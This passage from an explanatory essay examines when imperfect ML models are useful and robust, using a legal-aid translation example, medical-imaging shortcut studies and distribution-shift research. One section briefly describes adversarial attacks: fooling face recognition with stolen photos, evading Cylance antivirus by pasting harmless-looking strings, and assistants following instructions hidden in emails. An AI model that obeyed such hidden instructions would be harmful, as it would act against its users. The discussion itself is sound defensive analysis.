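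C is the hardest number to find, and many lawyers would refuse to put a price on a failed asylum claim. But they only have to judge whether an average material error costs more or less than $9,900. If errors often go uncorrected until the decision and help cause the claim to fail, C is surely higher, and the office should use human translators for Spanish as well. If a caseworker nearly always catches them when going through the statement with the client, C could be a few hundred dollars.

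Doctors use a relative of this rule. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed it in 2006 for judging models that predict disease, under the name of net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − false positives / n × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the probability of disease at which a patient would be undecided about treatment. A patient who is undecided at a risk of 10% in effect considers one missed case as bad as nine unnecessary treatments, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 healthy people. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06. Treating everyone scores 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, and treating no one also scores 0, so the model is worth using even though it misclassifies 200 people.

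Both rules are only as good as the alternative used for comparison. A company selling translation software has a reason to compare it with no translation at all, and that may be a fair comparison for an office that can't afford translators. Even then, using the software isn't necessarily better, because an official may hold a wrong date in a translated statement against the client, a risk the office avoids by submitting no statement. The rule also requires an error rate measured in conditions like those of actual use, which the office doesn't have for Dari.

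### The buyer saves and somebody else pays

The most practical objection is that the person who chooses the tool seldom pays for its errors. Suppose a wrong statement costs the office $200 in staff time and the client $4,800. Counting only the office's costs, a Pashto statement costs $1 + 20% × $200 = $41 with the machine and $100 + 1% × $200 = $102 with a human. The office would choose the machine, even though the full cost is $1,001 with the machine and $150 with a human.

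C has to include the client's loss, so a tool that is cheap only for its buyer isn't useful in the sense meant here. But counting that loss in C won't change what the office does unless a liability rule, a funding condition or a regulator makes the office bear the loss.

The choice is harder when the machine is cheaper even after counting the cost of its errors. Switching from human translators to the machine for the office's 900 Spanish statements saves $89,100 a month. It also produces nine more statements with material errors, which at $5,000 each cost $45,000, mostly to clients. The total gain is $44,100, but the nine affected clients are worse off and get none of the saving. The office might spend it on representing more people, which would be a decent defence of the switch. The cost rule can't show whether that is fair, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.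 Anyone who thinks that no client should face more than a certain risk has to set that limit separately.

### Rare disasters

A rare error that does enormous damage can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 material errors cost $1,000 each, and the remaining one costs $10 million because somebody dies. The average is $10,999, which is above $9,900, so the office should use human translators even for Spanish.

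The office would have trouble learning this from experience. The machine makes about 18 material errors a month in Spanish, or 216 a year, and there is roughly an 80% chance that none of them is fatal. After a quiet year the office would probably estimate C at $1,000 and conclude that the machine was a bargain at $21 a statement, compared with $110. Estimates of C therefore have to include harm that hasn't happened yet.

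The machine's errors may also occur together. If a software update makes it mistranslate the name of a month, every statement that mentions that month will be wrong, while human translators working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The expected cost might be the same in both cases, but an office that can repair 18 bad statements a month might be unable to repair several hundred, so it has good reason to ask for more than a low average.

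For some narrow functions, such as the Post Office's accounts, near-perfection is the right standard. The usefulness rule allows for this, because a very high C makes almost any error rate too high.

### Attackers

An attacker also makes average accuracy misleading, by looking for inputs on which the model fails. A model that is wrong on one picture in ten thousand will be wrong every time if an attacker keeps sending it that picture. This is the strongest reason to care about the worst case, and it applies wherever somebody stands to gain from a mistake.

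Raff and colleagues argue that most applications nevertheless have no immediate need for attack-resistant models. Their argument is also a comparison of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the resistant model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

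z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the resistant model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Including the cost of the extra training would raise that minimum.

The answer changes a lot when attacks do more damage than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. In their example of a bank loan, an honest borrower who should have been refused may still repay the loan, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, then by their equation the resistant model can lose about 8.7 points of accuracy, more than nine times as much as before.

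They also expect attacks to be rare, because criminals usually have easier options. Someone who wants a false date in an English statement at the legal-aid office can give the false date in Spanish instead of crafting a text that makes the model mistranslate. Attacks also succeed less often without inside knowledge of the model. In one study they cite, the success rate fell from 100% to 33% or lower.

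The costliest of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues review involved a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals got past it with stolen photographs and faked video, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose relying on something other than faces, such as fingerprints or registration in person.

They reach the opposite conclusion about Cylance, an antivirus program. Anyone could buy it, take it apart, and find the strings of text that it treated as signs of a harmless file. Pasting those strings into a malicious file was enough to get the file past Cylance. They see few remedies other than a more resistant model. They recommend such models where attackers can take the product apart or have already stolen the data behind it, and for governments, banks, and companies whose models other firms build into their own products. They think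 everyone else should at least include resistance in their long-term plans, since attackers will turn to the model once the easier routes are closed.

This is reasonable advice for a spam filter or a model that sorts invoices, but Raff and colleagues mostly relied on their own judgement for the likelihoods behind it. None of their eight cases involves a language model that follows instructions hidden in a text it reads, which is a risk for any assistant that opens emails from strangers. Anything that makes attacks easier also raises p, which makes resistance more valuable.

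### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also sets a standard short of perfection. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup plans, and protect it against attacks to a degree that suits the risks. The article gives no figures, so someone still has to decide what level is appropriate for each use.

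The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to help examine asylum applications. A translation tool in a private legal-aid office is probably not on it, even if the statements it translates end up in the same files.

As passed, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2027 to those built into products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies that must comply should check the date in the current text of the Act.

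## Deployment that resembles the training data

When deployment matches training, the test error predicts the error in use within a known margin, so a buyer can judge before launch whether a model will be useful. A model is robust here if its measured error rate is tolerable and doesn't get worse in use. This is the easiest case for machine learning. A low test error can still mislead, partly because it is an average and partly because it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers.

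### How far off a test error can be

Suppose the makers of the legal-aid office's machine tested it on 10,000 statements, 9,000 in Spanish and 1,000 in Pashto, and found material errors in 3.8%. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far that figure is likely to be from the true rate for the whole distribution. For n test examples and any margin ε,

probability that the measured and true rates differ by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

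Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n

For 10,000 statements, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.4% and 5.2%. For the 1,000 Pashto statements, the margin is about 4.3 points, so the true Pashto rate is probably between 15.7% and 24.3%. Halving a margin requires four times as many examples.

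The bound holds for any distribution and any true rate if the examples are independent and the developers settled on the model before looking at the results. That generality makes the margin wide. Low error rates fluctuate less than rates near 50%. The usual calculation for opinion polls accounts for this and gives margins of about 0.4 points for the whole test and 2.5 points for Pashto. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an exact method whose margin is never above about 1 point for 10,000 examples.

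The office can use these margins to decide which languages to give the machine. If the average material error costs $5,000, the machine is the better choice wherever its error rate is below about 3%. Even the low end of the Pashto range is far above that, so the office can rule out the machine for Pashto without further testing. For Spanish, Hoeffding's bound allows a true rate of up to 3.4%, which would reverse the decision to use the machine, but the narrower polling margin of 0.3 points makes a rate that high very unlikely.

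*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. A model can meet that aggregate standard and still perform badly for the people who most need it to work.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

If the office did not record each client's language, it would not know that its Pashto speakers get worse translations. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for subgroups that nobody had recorded. One of their models was built to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They scored it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly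 chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model's AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and then checked the whole test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 in the 80% of cases with a drain and 0.77 in the rest. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger and whose doctors may not yet know what is wrong.

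A model's accuracy on a small subgroup is hard to measure, even when the subgroup is known. Another model detected 98.1% of hip fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. The gap was statistically significant, but the test set contained only 38 subtle fractures, so Hoeffding's margin of error for the 90.0% figure is 22 percentage points.

Reviewing errors by hand takes specialists a lot of time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple program that groups images by the features the model has computed. It worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error group and 17% of images in the high-error group. On X-rays of arms and legs, it failed to separate the subgroups they already knew about.

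The office could have the same problem among its Spanish speakers. If 5% of them speak Spanish as a second language, and the machine makes material errors in 21% of those clients' statements and 1% of the other Spanish speakers' statements, the overall error rate for Spanish is still 2%. An office that doesn't ask clients about their first language would have no reason to look further.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medical imaging, where systems can do well on average while failing on clinically important groups of patients, and the details developers have on file often don't match those groups. Most training methods that protect the worst-off group require at least rough knowledge of what the groups are. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in grouping images by a model's own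 features. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a scanner processed the image, so its features may no longer contain the difference that explains the errors.

### Equal scores from different models

Two models with the same test error can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random initial values of the parameters, then determine which of these models the developers get.

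The simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Infections initially grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and we can learn only this rate from early case counts. With invented values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

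D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, varying only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

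Pixelated images are out-of-distribution for these models, so the ordinary test error could not be expected to predict their performance on them. But even on the ordinary test images, any two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average, despite having almost the same accuracy. If the office's supplier retrained its machine and again measured 3.8%, the total number of errors would probably stay about the same, but the errors could appear in different clients' statements.

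Versions of a model with similar test scores can also differ in how much they rely on stereotypes. In another experiment, 100 versions of a language model all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a standard test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them sentences whose wording settles the answer, and measured how strongly each version instead matched "he" or "she" to occupations based on the share of women in them. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores could not have identified the less stereotyped versions.

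These networks are small and old by today's standards. A larger one in the same study, first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, was right on 55.5% of the pixelated images. More training data raised the average, but the larger network's copies still varied eight times as much on those images as on ordinary ones.

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five qualities in more than 500 image models: in-distribution accuracy, accuracy under distribution shift, resistance to attack, how well a model's stated confidence matched its results, and its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. These qualities were largely independent. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, warns in its summary that improving measured qualities may leave unmeasured ones, including real-world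 performance, unchanged. It also reports that starting from a model already trained on broad data improved reliability overall but slightly reduced in-distribution accuracy.

### Shortcuts that work in the test

A model can also get the right answers by relying on a misleading clue, which researchers call a shortcut. If the healthy blood samples come from students and the diseased ones from older men, a blood test can seem to detect the disease when it only distinguishes the two groups. In a collection of chest X-rays where most patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated, a model can detect the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung.

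In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

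The pooled figure can be higher than both of the others because the AUC compares pairs of patients. In roughly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH, so recognizing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the two hospitals' X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

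To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. They also tested each model on X-rays from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
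|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on the ordinary test and the worse it seemed to do elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is far too large to be due to chance.

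The shortcut matters even if the model is used only at the two hospitals where it works. The pooled AUC of 0.931 would hold up there, but it doesn't measure what a doctor needs. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital she is in and has to tell her own patients apart, which the model does with an AUC of 0.805.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays without error by whether they came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

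A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from the NIH. It did very well on held-back images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

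DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the detector, and the maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. Zech and colleagues consider such maps inexact, but DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the detector's output more than almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, made the detector more confident that the patient had COVID-19.

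A test at a new hospital might not expose every shortcut. The difference in patient positioning also existed in the Spanish collection, so the detector could use it there too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of disease. They want developers to examine what a medical model relies on before anyone uses it on patients.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading scans. It adds that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. A translation model could take shortcuts too. If nearly all the training statements about one prison dated the arrest to 2021, the model might write "2021" wherever a scan was illegible,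 and it would usually be right in the test too.

### A second test set made the same way

The most direct check on a test score is to repeat the test with new examples. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, uploaded in roughly the same years, and hired workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions.

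Every model did worse on the new photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points. Chance couldn't explain these gaps, because the margin of error was only about 1 point. Years of tuning models to the old test images probably couldn't explain them either, because then the newest models would have lost the most, and they tended to lose the least.

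Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. They knew what share of workers had agreed with each photograph's label, so they built two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs with higher agreement. On the set with the highest agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, whereas on the first new set it had been 11.8 points lower. They took this as evidence that image models are brittle even under very small changes.

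In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attribute most of the drop to how the new photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by workers' agreement, but had asked only about ten workers per photograph. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where the coins in one pile always land heads and those in the other are fair. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and seem to match the trick coins. Similarly, some of the new photographs had high agreement by luck. When 40 workers looked at each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

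This supports the idea that the new photographs were harder, but it weakens the case that the models are brittle, because the two sets were less alike than they had seemed. The sets may also differ in age. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) reports that some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, after the original collection was complete.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop in accuracy on the new photographs to the scoring method. A photograph of a desk may also show a lamp and a keyboard, but only one of these counts as correct under the usual score. By their count, 48% of the new photographs have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. They tested 315 models, whose accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points on the usual score. When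 any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under 1 point.

Their explanation depends on those two percentages, which come from separate relabelling projects. An earlier study that they cite checked 1,000 photographs from each set by hand and found several valid labels in 34.4% of the new photographs and 30.0% of the old ones. If those figures are closer to the truth, the relabelling of the new set may have been more generous, which would make the models look better on it. Some of the gap remains even on Anzaku and colleagues' own figures.

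How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Someone who wanted photographs tagged with anything they contain would have lost little with the best of those 78 models, but someone who needed one particular label and had planned on 82.9% accuracy would have been disappointed, whichever explanation is right.

A model's performance can also drop within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The model's training data came from the first set, which ended in February 2021, and its AUC on that set was 0.76. Its AUC was 0.67 on the second set, which continued until January 2022.

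## Deployment that differs from the training data

When the inputs a model receives in deployment differ from its training data, its test error no longer directly predicts its error rate in use. For some changes, an engineer can still calculate the new error rate from the old test results with simple arithmetic, but for others the old results are no help.

### What can change

The distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and correct answers splits into parts in two ways:

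P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) is how often each input appears, and P(Y) is how often each answer is the right one. P(Y given X) is how likely each answer is to be right for a particular input, and P(X given Y) is how often each input appears among those with a particular right answer. Engineers name some shifts after which of these distributions changes and others after the subgroups involved.

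| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(X), but not P(Y given X) | Clients send photographs of handwritten pages instead of typed text |
| Changed frequency of answers (label shift) | P(Y), but not P(X given Y) | An epidemic makes a disease more common, with the same symptoms |
| Changed relation between input and answer (concept shift) | P(Y given X) | Clients start to write the month before the day, so "03/04" means March 4 and not April 3 |
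| Changed mix of subgroups (subpopulation shift) | The share of each subgroup | More of the office's clients speak Pashto |
| Wholly new inputs | A subgroup appears that the training data lacked | The first Dari speaker arrives |

These kinds overlap. An increase in Pashto statements also changes P(X), for example, while the right translation of any given statement stays the same.

When the frequency of each answer changes, a model's output can mean something different even if its accuracy stays the same. The disease model from the net-benefit example flags 80 of 100 ill patients and 180 of 900 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 31% chance of being ill (80 out of 260). If an epidemic raises the number of ill patients to 500 in 1,000, and the model still flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, it flags 400 ill patients and 100 healthy ones. It still misclassifies 200 people, but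 a flagged patient now has an 80% chance of being ill.

A changed relation is hard to notice, because the inputs can look the same as before. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020, when a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of it. Both symptoms were less common with the 2022 variants. The symptoms of infected people changed, so by the definitions in the table this is closer to a changed relation, although Freiesleben and Grote call it a label shift.

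Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. If a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients. Loan applicants may make small transactions just to raise their credit scores. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on the new data, but then people react to the retrained model. A language model that works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, also creates some of its own inputs. One wrong step can produce an error message or a half-finished file unlike anything in its tests.

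The kind of shift also affects which remedies work. *OoD-Bench* (2022) sorted common test datasets into two groups by the kind of shift that dominated them, and found that training methods that were strong on one kind were limited on the other.

### A new mix and a new language

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat a distribution as a mixture of subgroups, each with its own weight. If only the weights change, the new error rate is a new weighted average of the old ones. For the legal-aid office's machine,

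overall error rate = Spanish share × 2% + Pashto share × 20%

When 10% of the statements are in Pashto, the overall rate of material errors is the earlier 3.8%. If half are in Pashto, the rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The office can then expect 110 statements a month with a material error instead of 38, even though the system has not changed.

The office could have predicted this before the first new client arrived, using only the expected mix and the separate error rates. The makers' test of 10,000 statements measured those rates well enough to put the forecast within about 1.2 percentage points. The office could not have made the calculation from the 3.8% average alone.

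Its division of labour is also still worthwhile after the change. The monthly cost of using the machine for Spanish and human translators for Pashto, including the cost of errors, rises from $105,900 to $125,500, which is still less than the $150,000 for using human translators throughout.

The forecast assumes that the new Pashto statements resemble the old ones. If the newcomers speak a different dialect, or dictate their statements instead of writing them, the statements themselves have changed as well as the mix, and the 20% may be wrong.

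Now suppose that 800 of the month's 1,000 statements are in Spanish, 100 in Pashto and 100 in Dari. The machine should make material errors in about 16 of the Spanish statements and 20 of the Pashto ones. The test data provide no estimate for Dari, so the machine could make material errors in anywhere from none to all 100 of those statements. The overall rate must therefore lie between 3.6% and 13.6%.

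To get one, the office needs Dari statements with correct translations. Suppose a translator checks the machine's work on 100 of them and finds material errors in 40. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true rate between about 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out using the machine, because at $5,000 per material error the machine is worth using only if its error rate is below about 3%.

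### Why no general guarantee exists

Estimating the error rate from the untranslated Dari statements alone would be cheaper. Theory gives an upper limit on the error in a new setting, but part of that limit can't be calculated without correct answers from that setting.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the result for models that answer yes-or-no questions. Leaving out an allowance for the limited size of the samples, it is

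error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs are, relative to the family of models from which the developers chose. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models. Developers can estimate it using inputs from both settings, without the correct answers. In practice, they can approximate it by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate that model is, the larger the divergence.

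The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that any single model in the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let J be that best all-round model. In the new setting, the model in use can be wrong only where J is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can be higher on the new inputs than on the old ones by at most half the divergence. On the old inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The new error is therefore at most the model's old error, plus half the divergence, plus J's error rates in the two settings. If the model's old error is 4%, half the divergence is 10%, and J is wrong 3% of the time in the old setting and 5% in the new one, the new error is at most 4% + 10% + 3% + 5% = 22%.

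The 5% is hard to determine because it is an error rate in the new setting, and measuring it requires labelled data from that setting, meaning inputs with their correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well in both settings, which makes λ small. This assumption is often reasonable. In their example, a spam filter built for one group of users is given to another, and people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

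But the assumption matters a lot, as the example of swapped cat and dog labels shows. The pictures are the same before and after the swap, so the divergence is zero, and a model that was perfect before the swap has an old error of zero. Any model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. The bound correctly allows for the model being wrong every time, but only because of λ, the one term that an engineer with unlabelled pictures couldn't have calculated.

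Even with a small λ, the limit may be too high to be useful. Suppose the office had a model that decides whether a statement mentions an arrest. Pashto uses some letters that Dari doesn't, and neither shares an alphabet with Spanish, so a good classifier could tell Dari statements from the rest almost perfectly. Half the divergence would then be close to 100%, and the limit would rule nothing out. The arrest model could still have an error rate of only 1% on Dari.

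Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled inputs using less formal methods, such as measuring the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that most do well when the images are artificially corrupted but generally fail when the shift is natural.

### Measured losses in ten datasets

When there is no guarantee of how a model will perform, the best evidence comes from testing it on new data and counting its mistakes. Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite pictures from later years. On all ten, standard models did substantially worse after the shift.

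One task was to decide whether a small patch of tissue contained a tumour. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on slides from the hospitals in the training data and 70.3% on slides from a hospital not in that data. The laboratories had stained and scanned their slides differently.

In another task, spotting toxic comments on news sites, accuracy was 92.2% over all comments but 56.0% in the worst subgroup, where tossing a coin would have scored 50%. The subgroups depended on which demographic groups a comment mentioned. This drop differs from the first because the training data contained comments from every subgroup. As with the office's Pashto speakers, the weakness was there from the start, but it would show up in the average only if such comments became more common.

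A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new examples are harder for any model. One of the ten tasks was to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training pictures from Europe and test pictures from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the crop grows densely, so some regions are more difficult than others. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some North American pictures and tested both on the same North American fields. The second scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%. Since the test pictures were identical, the 13.7-point gap reflects what the first model's training data lacked.

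They had no such comparison for the tumour slides, so the new hospital's slides might have been harder. This is probably not the main reason, because in a later experiment some models reached about 95% at both the old hospitals and the new one.

These ten datasets don't show how often real shifts hurt a model's performance, because Koh and colleagues chose shifts that caused large drops. They left out other real shifts that made little difference, such as driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users.

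They also tried three training methods designed to handle shift. On the tumour slides, all three did worse on average than standard training, with accuracies of 59.5% to 68.4%. On the toxic comments, a method that concentrates on whichever subgroup has the highest loss raised the worst subgroup's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This difference makes sense because the developers had examples of comments from the neglected subgroup but no slides from the new hospital.

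*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) likewise found that careful standard training matched the best specialised methods on seven image datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), this work showed that previously reported gains came largely from inconsistent testing.

### When better test scores carry over

Models often lose accuracy on new data, but the loss can be surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data against its accuracy on in-distribution data. They stretched both axes so that a step from 98% to 99% took up more room than a step from 50% to 51%.

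For many shifts, the models' scores on the new data, plotted against their scores on the old data, fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², a common measure of fit that is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, where the new images came from later years. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a remade version of CIFAR-10. The lines lay below the diagonal where the two scores would be equal, so the models did worse on the new data, but by an amount predictable from their old scores.

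A simplified theory in the same paper suggests how this can happen. Imagine the examples of two classes as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together and also nudges them in a random direction. With so many directions available, a random one is unlikely to matter much to any particular model, so all models lose accuracy in the same way. If the centres end up at 70% of their original distance, and the clouds stay as spread out as before, then

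| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 81.5% |
| 95% | about 87.5% |
| 99% | about 94.8% |

According to the theory, the linear trend no longer holds if an attacker who knows the models chooses the worst direction instead of a random one.

The line means that whichever of two models does better on the old test will probably also do better on the new data. It doesn't give the missing error rate for Dari. To draw the line, somebody has to score several models on labelled data from the new setting.

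Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions does not always have a linear relationship with accuracy in familiar ones. On the tumour slides, models that were right about 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. For CIFAR-10 pictures, a linear fit had an R² of 0.99 when simulated fog was added but 0.44 when random noise was added. Miller and colleagues traced part of this difference to how the noise was spread across the picture, since noise that varied in the same pattern as the pictures raised the R² to 0.93. They had no general theory of which shifts would produce a linear relationship.

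### The dispute over the line

Many researchers took the lines as encouraging evidence that models did not often gain their test scores from shortcuts, which are misleading clues that later fail. If models had relied on them often, those with the highest scores should have lost the most accuracy on new data, and mostly they didn't.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that the tests were at fault. A test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to wrong answers on that test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and so might take any animal on grass for a cow. The model would still correctly label cows in other meadows, so a test would need pictures such as a camel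 on grass to expose the shortcut.

Salaudeen and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most of the leading datasets still showed a line, and they call such datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. They prefer data from before and after a real upheaval, such as a pandemic, which can break the link between a shortcut and the right answer.

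None of this makes the measured lines wrong. A company that will classify next year's satellite images can learn something from how models did on images from later years, even if the test exposed no shortcuts. But if a hospital's model might be detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, the hospital can't use a line measured on other data to judge how the model will do on patients who haven't been treated yet. Stanford HAI reports the advice that researchers should prioritize tests without a line. That is good advice for finding shortcuts, but a poor rule for anyone whose deployment resembles a test that has a line.

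Another objection is that a line can come from averaging unlike examples. Suppose that from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on half of the new pictures and falls from 60% to 50% on the other half. The average still rises, from 60% to 70%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used datasets for subsets of the out-of-distribution examples on which models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower. They found such subsets, some containing more than half of the out-of-distribution examples. A search like this could pick out some examples by luck, but the examples in a subset had recognisable content in common, which makes the finding more convincing.

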